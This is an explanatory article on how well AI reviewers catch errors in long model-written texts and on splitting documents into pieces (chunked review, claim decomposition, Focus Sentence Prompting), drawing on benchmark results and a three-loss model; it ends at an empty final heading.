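# Splitting Long AI Outputs into Short Pieces for AI Review: What It Catches and What It Misses

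## Why AI reviewers miss errors in long texts, and four ways to split the work

An AI reviewer is a language model that is asked to find the errors in a text, increasingly a text that another language model wrote. In a forty-page report on the heat pump market, for example, some growth rates may not follow from the tables beside them, and a recommendation on page 38 may rest on a figure that differs from the one on page 12. The simplest way to look for such errors is whole-document review, which means giving the model the entire report in one call and asking it to list everything that is wrong.

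When an AI reviewer is asked to list the errors in a long text, its list is often short and far from complete. Reviewers tend to find a smaller share of the errors in a long text than in a short one, so people have tried splitting the text into pieces, which helps reviewers catch some errors but hides others.

People hand the job to a model because careful reading is slow. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid experienced contractors to review short pieces of model-written code. The contractors took a median of about fifty minutes per piece and still caught fewer of the planted bugs than the models did. Volume is the other pressure. One machine learning conference, ICLR 2026, received 19,814 submissions and needed roughly 80,000 reviews, according to Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*

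### How to score a reviewer

Models read text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. At 500 words a page, the forty-page heat pump report comes to about 27,000 tokens. The context window is the number of tokens a model can handle in one call. A window of 128,000 tokens would hold the report more than four times over, but models start to have trouble with texts well short of the window's limit.

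Suppose the report contains 10 errors and the reviewer returns 8 findings, of which 6 are real. Recall is the share of the errors present that the reviewer reports, so 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of the findings that are real: 6 out of 8, or 75%. The 2 remaining findings are false alarms, and someone has to spend time dismissing them. With TP for real errors reported, FN for real errors missed and FP for false alarms:

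$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Many papers fold the two into one number, F1, their harmonic mean, which comes to 67% in this example.

Precision is easier to measure than recall because a person can check each finding. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Measuring recall requires knowing every error in the text, and nobody knows that for a real document. Researchers usually get around this by planting errors and counting how many the checker finds. The same AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

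The alternative is to collect errors that authors have admitted to. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) gathered 91 errors serious enough for a correction or a retraction, from 83 papers averaging about 12,900 tokens plus figures. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, reached 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. The precision measure is harsh because any finding outside the 91 counts as a false alarm, even if it is correct. When experts checked model findings on two of the papers, however, they found only one real error missing from the list, a wrong unit.

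### What length and position do

Research papers are hard as well as long, so an AI reviewer's low score on them does not show that length is the cause. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to keep the error the same and vary how much text surrounds it.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models detect a false or harmful statement in answers of different lengths. The researchers had a model write answers to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a bad statement into one copy of each answer and a similar but correct or harmless statement at the same spot in a second copy. The model being tested had to prefer the second copy. GPT-4o did relatively well at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as the answers grew. It also did worse when the bad statement was in the middle than when it was near either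 end. The test's 7,200 pairs match a design with one planted statement per pair (100 instructions, two kinds of error, 36 combinations of length and position), so the longer answers were not harder simply because they contained more planted errors.

This evidence is limited because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and 8,000 tokens is about twelve pages, well short of forty. Huang and colleagues also tested a small classifier, a model that outputs a score instead of text. Its accuracy held up much better as length increased, though it was biased toward errors near the end. So the decline comes from how some models process long text rather than from length itself.

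Errors in real document types show a similar pattern. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) divides financial documents into thirds. Models found errors most easily in the last third, less easily in the first, and least easily in the middle. On the English documents, GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, had 50% recall and 57% precision.

An AI reviewer can also miss a gap in a proof because it doesn't know the subject well enough, and a shorter text is unlikely to help with that. One algebraic geometry paper that Son and colleagues collected had been withdrawn because of a gap in the core arguments for two theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. An expert who checked the objections found that o3 had faulted a correct calculation, and that Gemini had relied on a false claim of the sort a student makes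 from a misremembered fact.

An earlier benchmark, DeltaBench, found the decline in the long working that reasoning models write out before they answer. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 of these chains, averaging about 4,400 tokens, and had people mark the faulty sections. They then asked models to identify those sections, including GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, with an F1 of 40.8%, 57% recall and 37% precision. Scores were markedly lower on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. He and colleagues did not control the length of the chains, and longer chains presumably come from harder problems, so some of the drop may be due to difficulty.

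They also tested process reward models, which score a chain one section at a time. Their performance was steadier as length grew but worse overall, with the best model reaching an F1 of 29.2%. This is an early hint that checking in pieces can prevent the drop in performance on longer texts without producing a better reviewer.

Newer models have since replaced the ones DeltaBench tested, and one of its findings looks outdated. In DeltaBench, reasoning models had no advantage as reviewers, and o1-preview scored below GPT-4o-mini. A few months later, on the papers of Son and colleagues, o3 had a recall of 21.1%, against 6.0% for GPT-4.1, a model without extended reasoning. All the absolute rates above come from models of 2024 and 2025 and have probably changed since. Higher scores on long documents alone would not show whether the gap between short and long texts has closed.

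### Overlooking an error, or leaving it off the list

An AI reviewer may list only a few errors in a long text for two possible reasons. It may overlook errors even though the text containing them is in its context window. Or it may stop after a reply of ordinary length, with perhaps half a dozen points, however many errors remain.

There is decent evidence that AI reviewers overlook errors in long texts. In the test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o only had to choose between two texts, so a habit of writing short lists cannot explain why it did worse as length increased. The results on the financial documents also support overlooking, because the models did best on errors at the end, which a reviewer that worked from the top and quit early would have missed.

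But AI reviewers also stop listing errors before they have reported them all. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) includes a short passage in which a human annotator had marked four language errors. GPT-4o reported one. When the prompt suggested there were six, it reported exactly six, reaching that number by including trivia and non-errors such as the spacing around punctuation. This is a single case, but the passage was short, so its length doesn't explain the undercount.

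*ProReviewer* (2026) shows more directly that a system can notice an error without reporting it. The system keeps a log while it investigates a paper, then writes a review. On 115 papers with one planted error each, it caught 27% of the errors, the highest rate among the systems compared. Some of the errors it missed appeared in its log but not in its review.

McAleese and colleagues found that code critiques with more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include an invented one.

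Chance also affects which errors a reviewer finds. In a single run, o3 found 18.4% of the errors that Son and colleagues had collected, and four runs together found 37.8%, with the whole paper in the context window every time. Twenty calls on two pages each will nearly always find more errors than one call on all forty pages, so a fair test of splitting compares them with twenty calls that each cover all forty pages.

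The explanations call for different fixes. If the reviewer overlooks errors, the fix is to give it less text. If it stops listing them, the fix is to ask it to continue, though this will probably produce more false alarms. Reviewing in parts does both, because each call has less to read and starts a new reply. An improvement from splitting therefore doesn't show which problem it solved. Work on long translations has measured the effect of reply length separately.

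### Four ways to split the work

Chunked review gives the reviewer one part of the text per call. The forty-page report might become twenty pieces of two pages, and a final step then merges the findings and removes duplicates. Some versions also keep a running summary of the definitions and claims so far, which the system updates after each piece and shows with the next one. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compares a reviewer of this type with a single plain prompt on research papers. The chunked reviewer's recall was 10 to 18 points higher for errors in claims, reasoning and experiments, and almost the same for altered symbols in formulas.

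Another approach splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and are either true or false. For example, "The company, founded in 2009, doubled its Norwegian sales last year" contains two claims. A checker who sees only "it doubled its Norwegian sales last year" can't verify it without knowing which company and which year it refers to. The system therefore rewrites each claim with the names and dates filled in, a step called decontextualization, and then judges the claims one by one.

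In retrieval-assisted checking, the system fetches passages or web pages relevant to each claim and checks whether they support it. Checking a claim about Norwegian heat pumps, for example, no longer relies on what the model learned in training, but it does rely on the search finding the right page.

Recursive summarization mostly helps the human at the end of the process. A model summarizes each section, then summarizes the summaries, until one short text covers the whole report. A person can check any single step by comparing one summary with the few texts directly beneath it, without reading the full report. If a low-level summary drops a detail, nobody working from the summaries above it can recover it.

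### Local errors and interaction errors

All four methods share a weakness, which is that most checks cover only a small part of the text. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. A reader can recognize a local error from the piece that contains it. An interaction error lies in how two or more pieces fit together, so a reader can't recognize it from any single piece.

Alharbi planted both kinds of error in conference papers. In one of his examples, a sentence says that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline" but gives p = 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A reviewer can catch this error from the sentence alone. In another example, the speed-up is 2.5× in the abstract but 2.25× in the results section. Each passage is fine on its own, so a reviewer that sees them in separate calls can't detect the mismatch. Whether an error is local depends on how the text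 is split, and this one would be local if the abstract and the results were in the same piece.

Whole-document review still missed most interaction errors. Alharbi gave two open models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the full text of each paper and asked for an ordinary review. Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims and Qwen2.5-VL-72B caught 28%. For numbers that contradicted each other across sections, the rates were 36% and 1%, and neither model caught any case where he had reversed the direction of a reported trend. Adding a sentence that told the models to check the abstract against the results and tables raised overall detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. Having the full text allowed the models to compare passages, but they seldom did so unprompted.

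A reviewer that misses how two passages relate can also report an error that isn't there. In a chemistry paper that Son and colleagues examined, o3 flagged the optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M as inconsistent with the 0.2 M used in every synthesis. The figures were consistent because 0.2 M was the acid's concentration before mixing and the lower figure was its concentration in the final mixture. o3 made this mistake even though it had the whole paper. A reviewer with only one of the pages could not have connected the two figures, but it would also have had no reason to report a conflict.

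CriticGPT, the best-known early AI reviewer, was built to find local errors, as its makers acknowledged. It is a GPT-4-family model trained to critique code, described in a 2024 paper by McAleese and colleagues. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded them, so the team could score critiques against known errors. The contractors then rated competing critiques, a reward model learned to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

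A CriticGPT critique consists of quotations from the answer with a comment attached to each, a format that suits bugs found in one place. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, the post that accompanied the paper, says the work focused on "errors that can be pointed out in one place" and leaves dispersed errors to future work. The paper lists bugs spread across many lines among the cases the team had not investigated. It also notes that the code samples were typically quite short, with no support for programs that span several files.

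## When splitting helps: a model of three losses

Chunked review gives up some ability to catch interaction errors in exchange for a better chance of catching local ones. This helps only if length harms the review more than splitting does. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a way to compare the two harms. The paper covers long texts in general, with tasks such as summarizing a book, so its results need some adapting before they apply to review.

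The system in the paper has three roles. Worker models each process one piece of the text and write a short result. A manager model merges the results into one answer, and a planner model writes the instructions for the workers and the manager. In a chunked review, the workers review the pieces and the manager merges their reviews.

### Three ratios that multiply

Task loss is the score lost because of the split itself. Suppose a perfect answer scores 1, every worker writes the best possible notes on its piece within the format the system allows, and the best available merging step turns those notes into an answer. If that answer scores only 0.9, the task loss is 0.1. Better workers would not recover it, because it depended on something the notes could not carry.

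Next, if the notes stay perfect but the system uses its real merging step, the score might drop to 0.81 because the manager overlooks a note or combines two wrongly. This drop is merging loss. If the workers' actual notes then replace the perfect ones, the score might fall further, to 0.648. Xu and colleagues attribute this last drop to model loss, which comes from errors on the individual pieces.

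Write $S$ for the score at each stage, in the order just given: perfect, ideal, merged, actual. Then

$$\frac{S_{\text{actual}}}{S_{\text{perfect}}}=\underbrace{\frac{S_{\text{ideal}}}{S_{\text{perfect}}}}_{\text{task}}\times\underbrace{\frac{S_{\text{merged}}}{S_{\text{ideal}}}}_{\text{merging}}\times\underbrace{\frac{S_{\text{actual}}}{S_{\text{merged}}}}_{\text{model}}$$

The two middle scores each appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel, and the equation is true whatever the numbers are. In the example, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If the loss at each stage is $L=-\log(\text{ratio})$, then

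$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{merging}} + L_{\text{model}}$$

and the example gives roughly 0.105 + 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.433.

The identity always holds, so it predicts nothing, but it helps diagnose a disappointing system. For example, better workers reduce model loss but don't change task loss.

Task loss depends on the format of the notes as well as on the text. If the reviewers of the heat pump report list only the errors they found, the mismatch between page 12 and page 38 is lost. If they also list every figure on their pages, the merging step could in principle catch it. A running summary also reduces task loss, by carrying context forward to the next piece.

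*LLM×MapReduce*, which describes another system of this type, sorts the problems splitting causes into two kinds: those from dependencies between pieces and those from conflicts between pieces. The system resolves conflicts by weighing the confidence of each partial answer. That makes sense for answering questions, but in a review the conflict itself may be what needs reporting. If the merging step keeps only the likelier of two conflicting figures, the review will miss the error.

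Merging can also fail because the workers got the wrong instructions. Together AI's *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), a blog post from the company where several of the researchers work, gives the example of finding the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one piece holds 1, 8 and 9 and the other holds 2, 6 and 7. If each worker returns the second smallest number in its piece, the manager receives 8 and 6 but not the right answer, 2. Asking each worker for its two smallest numbers fixes this. The post classifies the failure as merging loss, which is a slightly awkward fit because the formal definition measures merging with perfect notes, and these notes are bad. The three losses are harder to separate in a running system than in their formal definitions.

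### The length beyond which splitting wins

Xu and colleagues also prove that a split system eventually beats a single model that takes in the whole text, even if the single model is the stronger one. They need two assumptions:

- The single model's loss grows faster than in proportion to length. If $T$ is the length, $L(T)/T$ rises without limit.
- The pieces stay the same size however long the text gets, and the loss per piece, including its share of the overhead, stays below some fixed ceiling.

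If each piece has $m$ tokens and a loss of at most $c$, the split system's total loss is at most $cT/m$, or $c/m$ per token. The single model's loss per token keeps rising, so beyond some length it is always above $c/m$, and splitting gives the lower loss.

The assumption that loss grows faster than in proportion to length is stronger than it sounds, because the loss is a logarithm of the score. Even if the loss only doubles when the length doubles, the score is squared, so a score of 0.8 falls to 0.64 after one doubling and 0.41 after two. The proof requires the loss to eventually grow faster than this.

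GPT-4o, the strongest model in the paper, doesn't fit this assumption. When it had to find, for example, the fifth largest number in a list, its accuracy fell from 0.54 at 64,000 tokens to 0.33 at 128,000, a loss 1.8 times as large. When it looked up a value by its key, it scored 1.00 at every length. Weaker models fit the assumption better. GPT-4o-mini's loss on number finding grew 2.2 times over the same doubling, and Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on key-value lookup fell from 0.91 to 0.15. But the assumption is about what happens as length goes to infinity, which no experiment that stops at 128,000 tokens can establish.

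The assumption can't hold on some tasks. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, however long the text, so its loss can't exceed log 4. One of the paper's six tasks has this form. Recall has no such floor, so error detection doesn't have this particular problem.

The ceiling on the loss per piece also covers task loss. In the appendix, Xu and colleagues assume that the task is feasible in pieces and that the overhead grows no faster than the text. Review may well break these assumptions. Twenty pieces form 190 pairs and forty form 780, so the number of places where two passages could contradict each other grows faster than the text. In the extreme case, where a document's only errors are interaction errors, separate reviewers score zero, the loss is infinite and the proposition doesn't apply.

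Even where the result applies, it only compares the two systems. The split system's loss may also grow with length, and past the crossover both systems could be useless. Splitting can also do better at a particular length without the assumptions. GPT-4o scored 0.33 on number finding when given the full 128,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, scored 0.57 when given pieces of 16,000.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

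In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues cut 128,000-token texts into equal pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. They used five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. All are of the GPT-4o generation, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern across tasks might still hold for newer models.

For two of the models, the paper gives nearly everything needed to compare the whole text with the pieces. Each range below runs from the result at the worst piece size to the result at the best.

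| Task | GPT-4o-mini, whole text | GPT-4o-mini, in pieces | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a number by rank | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Key-value lookup | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summarization | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
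| Naming a masked character | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

The scores are accuracies, except for open questions (F1) and summarization (ROUGE, which measures the overlap of words with a reference summary).

Splitting helped both models at every piece size on number finding, where each piece can be searched alone and the results are easy to merge. It also helped on questions and summaries, but only at a suitable piece size. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.46 with pieces of 4,000 tokens. With pieces of 1,000 tokens it scored 0.15, which was worse than with the whole text. On key-value lookup, splitting made a large difference for the two weaker models, although Xu and colleagues class it as a task where splitting makes little difference. Their description does fit GPT-4o, which had no room to improve, and the choice of piece size, which mattered little.

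Splitting failed only on the masked-character task, in which the model gets a long script with one speaker's name hidden and has to infer who it is from how the others talk to and about that person. No piece size beat the whole text, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.17 with two halves to 0.04 with the smallest pieces. Scores with the whole text were also low, at below 0.2. Together AI advises against splitting for tasks like this, where a clue on page 1 connects to something on page 100.

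An obvious fix is to let neighbouring pieces overlap. Xu and colleagues tried an overlap of 1,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B, and it helped little. With pieces of 16,000 tokens, the score on open questions dropped from 0.63 to 0.54, the summarization score rose from 0.24 to 0.25, and the masked-character score stayed at 0.07. This isn't surprising, because a thousand tokens is about a page and a half, which is long enough to keep a sentence from being cut in two but too short to bring together passages twenty pages apart.

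Fetching only the passages that matched the query, instead of reading everything, raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on key-value lookup from 0.15 to about 0.8, but on open questions it cut the score from 0.56 to 0.38 at best. Someone looking for unknown errors is even worse off, because they have no query to match.

Taking the best score from each range slightly overstates the benefit of splitting, since nobody knows the best piece size in advance. But a small trial can come close to finding it. Xu and colleagues tested five documents per candidate size and picked 16,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 70B on open questions, the same size that a full search found. A reviewer could similarly test piece sizes on a handful of documents with known errors.

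The experiment supports the three-loss account less directly than the table might suggest. Measuring the losses as defined would require perfect notes and a perfect merging step, which nobody has, so Xu and colleagues used proxies. They estimated model loss from the gap in results between a good piece size and a bad one, merging loss from the gap between a carefully planned set of prompts and a plain one, and task loss from how far the split system's results moved away from the single model's. The task-loss proxy is doubtful because it counts improvements as losses, and on number finding the split system did much better than the single model.

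Newer models probably need longer texts before splitting helps. *ChunkRank* (2026) compares split and whole documents using Claude Haiku 4.5. It found no statistically significant difference on questions that a single passage can answer, but whole documents did better on questions that combine several passages. The documents for the second kind of question averaged only about 1,300 tokens and were cut into 256-token pieces, so their length could hardly have hurt the model, while splitting could break many connections between passages. The result is therefore weak evidence, and it leaves open how much performance current models lose at 128,000 tokens.

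### From answering questions to finding errors

None of the six tasks is error detection. Each has one answer or one reference summary, and the model is told what to look for. An AI reviewer isn't told how many errors there are or what they look like, and it can also be wrong by reporting too much. The three-loss accounting still works for review, as an invented example shows.

A long report contains 20 local errors and 5 interaction errors. Whole-document review has 50% recall on both kinds, so it finds 12.5 errors on average. Chunked review has 80% recall on the local errors and 0% on the interaction errors, so it finds 16 on average. In terms of the three ratios, perfect reviewers of the pieces could find 20 of the 25 errors (0.8), the merging step loses nothing (1), and the actual reviewers find 80% of those 20 (0.8). The product is 0.64, compared with 0.5 for whole-document review.

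Let $s$ be the share of errors that are interaction errors. Chunked review finds more as long as $0.8(1-s) > 0.5$, which means $s$ below 37.5%. The general version, with $c$ for chunked recall on local errors and $w_L$ and $w_I$ for whole-document recall on local and interaction errors, is

$$s < \frac{c-w_L}{(c-w_L)+w_I}$$

The 50% recall on interaction errors is a generous assumption for whole-document review, since Alharbi's two models had recall of only 36% and 1% on contradictory numbers. If this recall, $w_I$, is 10% and everything else stays the same, the break-even share rises to 75%. Much of the case for chunked review therefore depends on whole-document review being poor at finding interaction errors, and a model that was better at comparing distant passages would weaken that case.

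Counting errors also treats them as equally important, but a recommendation based on the wrong figure may matter far more than a slip in one table. In the example, whole-document review finds 2.5 interaction errors on average and chunked review finds none, so whole-document review is better if an interaction error matters more than 2.4 times as much as a local one. Running both is better still for anyone with the resources, because together they would find at least 18.5 of the 25 errors on average.

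### False alarms over many pieces

So far the example has ignored false alarms. Suppose a reviewer raises a false alarm on 2% of the clean pieces it sees, which sounds excellent. Over 50 clean pieces, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$$

if the pieces are independent of each other. The expected number is 1, and it grows in step with the number of pieces, whether or not the text contains any errors. Next to 16 real findings, one false alarm is a small price. At 20% per piece there would be ten of them, and precision would fall from 94% to 62%.

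The 2% false-alarm rate is made up, and current reviewers may well do worse. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran twelve AI reviewers on recent papers, including copies with no planted errors. On 15 such machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 clear objections, and a set of model judges and automated checks ruled 12 of them false. That is only 9% of the objections, but it is nearly one false alarm per paper of about nine pages. GPT-5.5 was reviewing whole papers, so these results don't give a rate per piece, but 2% for every two pages looks optimistic.

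False alarms also affect the best piece size. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, filled a text with sentences that each gave the passcode to some coloured object, then asked for one particular passcode. A model given a piece without the right sentence was supposed to answer "I don't know". Llama 3 8B sometimes returned a passcode for the wrong object instead, even when the piece was very short. It missed the right sentence when pieces were large, and splitting the text into small pieces gave it more chances to return a wrong passcode, so its error was lowest at a size in between. Llama 3 70B was much less prone to these false alarms, and smaller pieces were mostly better for it.

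Chen and colleagues took a majority vote over the answers from the pieces, which discards stray answers when several pieces contain the right sentence. This doesn't work for review, because a real local error usually shows up in only one piece and gets one vote, the same as a false alarm. Overlapping the pieces also makes false alarms more likely. If each piece shares half its length with the next, the 50 pieces become 99, and with a 2% chance of a false alarm per piece, the chance of at least one rises from 64% to 86%.

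## Reviewing long translations one sentence at a time

Translation is one of the few fields in which people have already marked the errors in many texts, sentence by sentence. Researchers can therefore give an AI reviewer the same translations in pieces of different sizes and see whether its findings change. Domhan and Zhu (2025) did this in *Same evaluation, more tokens* and found that models report fewer errors when they receive more text at once.

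The marking follows a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics. An annotator highlights the faulty words (the error span), names the type of error and grades it as minor, major or critical. One example in Domhan and Zhu's prompt is a customer-service message translated from English into German. The translation leaves the word "involvement" in English and drops the phrase "the account holder", both major errors. It also addresses the customer with the informal "dir" instead of "Ihnen", a minor error. Each translation system's score is the sum of its errors, weighted by severity.

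### The same translations at three lengths

Domhan and Zhu took their texts from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The translations were from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Each segment was one or a few sentences long, and segments averaged 103 tokens, counting source and translation together. Domhan and Zhu joined the segments back into documents averaging 507 tokens, then joined random groups of five documents into texts averaging 2,713 tokens. They joined the human annotations in the same way, so a reviewer unaffected by length would report about the same number of errors per document at every size.

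Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o all reported fewer errors on longer inputs. Domhan and Zhu also checked how often a reviewer ranked two translation systems in the same order as the human annotators. This ranking accuracy fell as inputs got longer for Haiku and GPT-4o.

In a later version of the paper, Domhan and Zhu added open models, run times, and the number of errors reported per second. Multiplying run time by errors per second gives a rough total of reported errors for the whole test set. The table compares whole-document review with Focus Sentence Prompting, in which the model reviews one sentence at a time.

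| Model and method | Errors reported, single documents | Errors reported, groups of five | Ranking accuracy, single documents | Ranking accuracy, groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole text | 64,000 | 23,000 | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one sentence at a time | 120,000 | 116,000 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, whole text | 73,000 | 37,000 | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, one sentence at a time | 148,000 | 142,000 | 85.0% | 86.6% |

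When given the whole text at once, DeepSeek-V3 reported half as many errors on groups of five documents as on single documents, and Qwen2.5-32B reported about a third as many. Qwen's ranking accuracy stayed the same, so a reviewer can leave out most of the errors it would have reported and still rank systems equally well. Someone who wants to correct the translation needs those errors more than the ranking.

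These totals include false alarms, so they don't measure recall. Domhan and Zhu compared the highlighted characters with the human annotations, and F1 stayed below 0.3 for every method. On long inputs, F1 was higher for Focus Sentence Prompting than for whole-text prompting, so the extra findings were not all false alarms.

The human annotations are an imperfect standard too. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared independent annotations of the same translations from the 2023 competition. The F1 between human annotators was only 0.51, even when any overlap between two highlighted spans counted as a match. Some of an AI reviewer's apparent false alarms are therefore probably errors that one annotator missed or considered acceptable.

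### Why the lists are too short

Domhan and Zhu suspect that the models tend to write short replies. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all the errors in a document, its reply averaged about 300 tokens. When they asked about each segment separately and joined the replies, the total was about 1,000 tokens. In a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens, so a complete list of a document's errors would often be longer than almost any ordinary reply.

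The short replies don't prove this explanation, since a reviewer that noticed fewer errors would also write less. But the size of the documents makes it more plausible. A document has 507 tokens, half of them source text, which leaves only a few short paragraphs of translation. GPT-4o handled 1,000 to 2,000 tokens fairly well in the test by Huang and colleagues, so it is unlikely to have trouble reading 507.

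Domhan and Zhu replaced the three short examples in their standard prompt with five about as long as the text under review, which could have shown the model what a long list of errors looks like. The number of reported errors rose only slightly, and ranking accuracy still dropped sharply on long inputs. Asking for an overall quality score as well as a list of errors did not solve the problem either. The model gave the score after listing the errors, so a short list may have distorted it.

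Fine-tuning worked much better. Domhan and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of all three sizes from the 2023 competition. The number of errors it reported then varied less with text length, and its ranking accuracy stayed high. This held for all three language pairs, although only English to German appeared in the training data.

The fine-tuned model also reported fewer errors on segments and single documents than the other methods, but ranked the translation systems at least as well. Domhan and Zhu attribute this to its training data, in which human annotators had marked fewer but better-chosen errors. A longer list of errors is therefore not always better, and it is most useful to compare the lists that the same model produces for texts of different lengths.

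Models trained only to score translations can have the opposite bias. *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports that such models predict more error as translations grow longer. It traces the problem in one of them, MetricX-24, to training data with too few error-free long translations. The effect of length seems to depend heavily on a model's training data, which would explain why fine-tuning can reduce it.

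### Asking about one sentence with the whole text in view

Focus Sentence Prompting needs no training. In each call, the reviewer gets the full source text and the full translation, with instructions to list the errors in only one sentence of the translation. The next call includes the same texts but covers the next sentence.

Cutting up the text would also give the reviewer one sentence at a time, but without the context. Suppose an English manual describes a heat pump and later says "Switch it off." A German translator has to refer to the pump as "sie", because the German word for pump is feminine. A reviewer who sees only "Schalten Sie ihn aus", with a masculine pronoun, can't tell that it is wrong. With Focus Sentence Prompting, the reviewer can still check the earlier sentence. A reviewer can similarly check one part of a mathematical proof while keeping the whole proof in view.

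Keeping the whole text also avoids having to match pieces of the translation to pieces of the source before the review. Translators merge and split sentences, so the tenth sentence of the translation may correspond to the eighth and ninth of the source, and a wrong match can look like a translation error. With Focus Sentence Prompting, the model looks for the corresponding source passage itself, and the ranking results suggest that it usually finds the right one.

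The method also helps separate the two explanations for missed errors. The reviewer has just as much text in its context window as in whole-document review but reports far more errors, so the amount of text in the window can't be the main obstacle at these lengths. The reviewer has less to cover in each reply, but each prompt also tells it where to look, so closer reading could explain some of the improvement.

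### The cost of sending the document again

Take a document of 5,000 tokens, source and translation together, with 100 sentences in the translation. Whole-document review reads those 5,000 tokens once. If someone cuts the text into 100 sentence pairs, the calls also add up to about 5,000 tokens, plus the repeated instructions. Focus Sentence Prompting sends the whole document 100 times:

$$100 \times 5{,}000 = 500{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

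Prompt caching makes this much cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. The document therefore has to come first and the sentence in question last. If reading a stored token costs a tenth of the normal price, which is an assumption, the 100 calls cost as much as

$$5{,}000 + 99 \times 5{,}000 \times 0.1 = 54{,}500 \text{ tokens}$$

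Repeating each focus sentence at the end of its prompt adds perhaps 2,500 tokens. The input then costs about 11 times as much as in whole-document review, instead of about 100 times.

The number of input tokens still grows with the square of the length, because a document twice as long has twice as many sentences and each call contains twice as much text. A 27,000-token report with 1,000 sentences would need 27 million input tokens without caching. Asking about five sentences at a time would cut that to 5.4 million, but Domhan and Zhu did not test whether larger groups work as well.

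Running time increases much less than the number of input tokens, because models spend most of their time generating output. In Domhan and Zhu's tests of Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, Focus Sentence Prompting took 2 to 4.5 times as long as whole-text prompting. Much of the extra time went into reporting more errors, and both methods reported about the same number of errors per second.

### Errors the method can miss

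Focus Sentence Prompting reviews the translation one sentence at a time, so it never focuses on a source sentence that the translator left out. Domhan and Zhu acknowledge this and recommend fine-tuning where possible. A second pass could take each source sentence and look for where the translation covers it, but they did not try this.

Comparing a translation's length with its source's catches only large omissions. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Focus Sentence Prompting as their main quality measure. They also checked lengths, and planned to inspect any translation whose length ratio to the source fell outside 0.8 to 1.2. Omitting one sentence in a hundred would change that ratio by only about 0.01.

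Repeated sentences can also cause confusion, since the reviewer may not know which copy the prompt refers to. Numbering the sentences would fix that.

A more serious gap is that Domhan and Zhu did not analyse whether their reviewers caught interaction errors, such as inconsistent terms or wrong pronouns, which depend on distant sentences. Their longest inputs combined five unrelated documents, so they contain few such errors beyond those within each document. Random grouping isolates the effect of length well, but it provides little evidence of how a reviewer handles a long report whose parts depend on one another.

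The experiment therefore doesn't show that the reviewer uses the context it is given, which would be the main advantage of sending the full document instead of cutting it up. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) raises the same objection to research on translation evaluation in general, and tests for the problem by corrupting the surrounding text and checking whether the evaluation changes. If shuffling the other 99 sentences left a reviewer's findings unchanged, there would be little reason to send them.

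### Evidence from newer models

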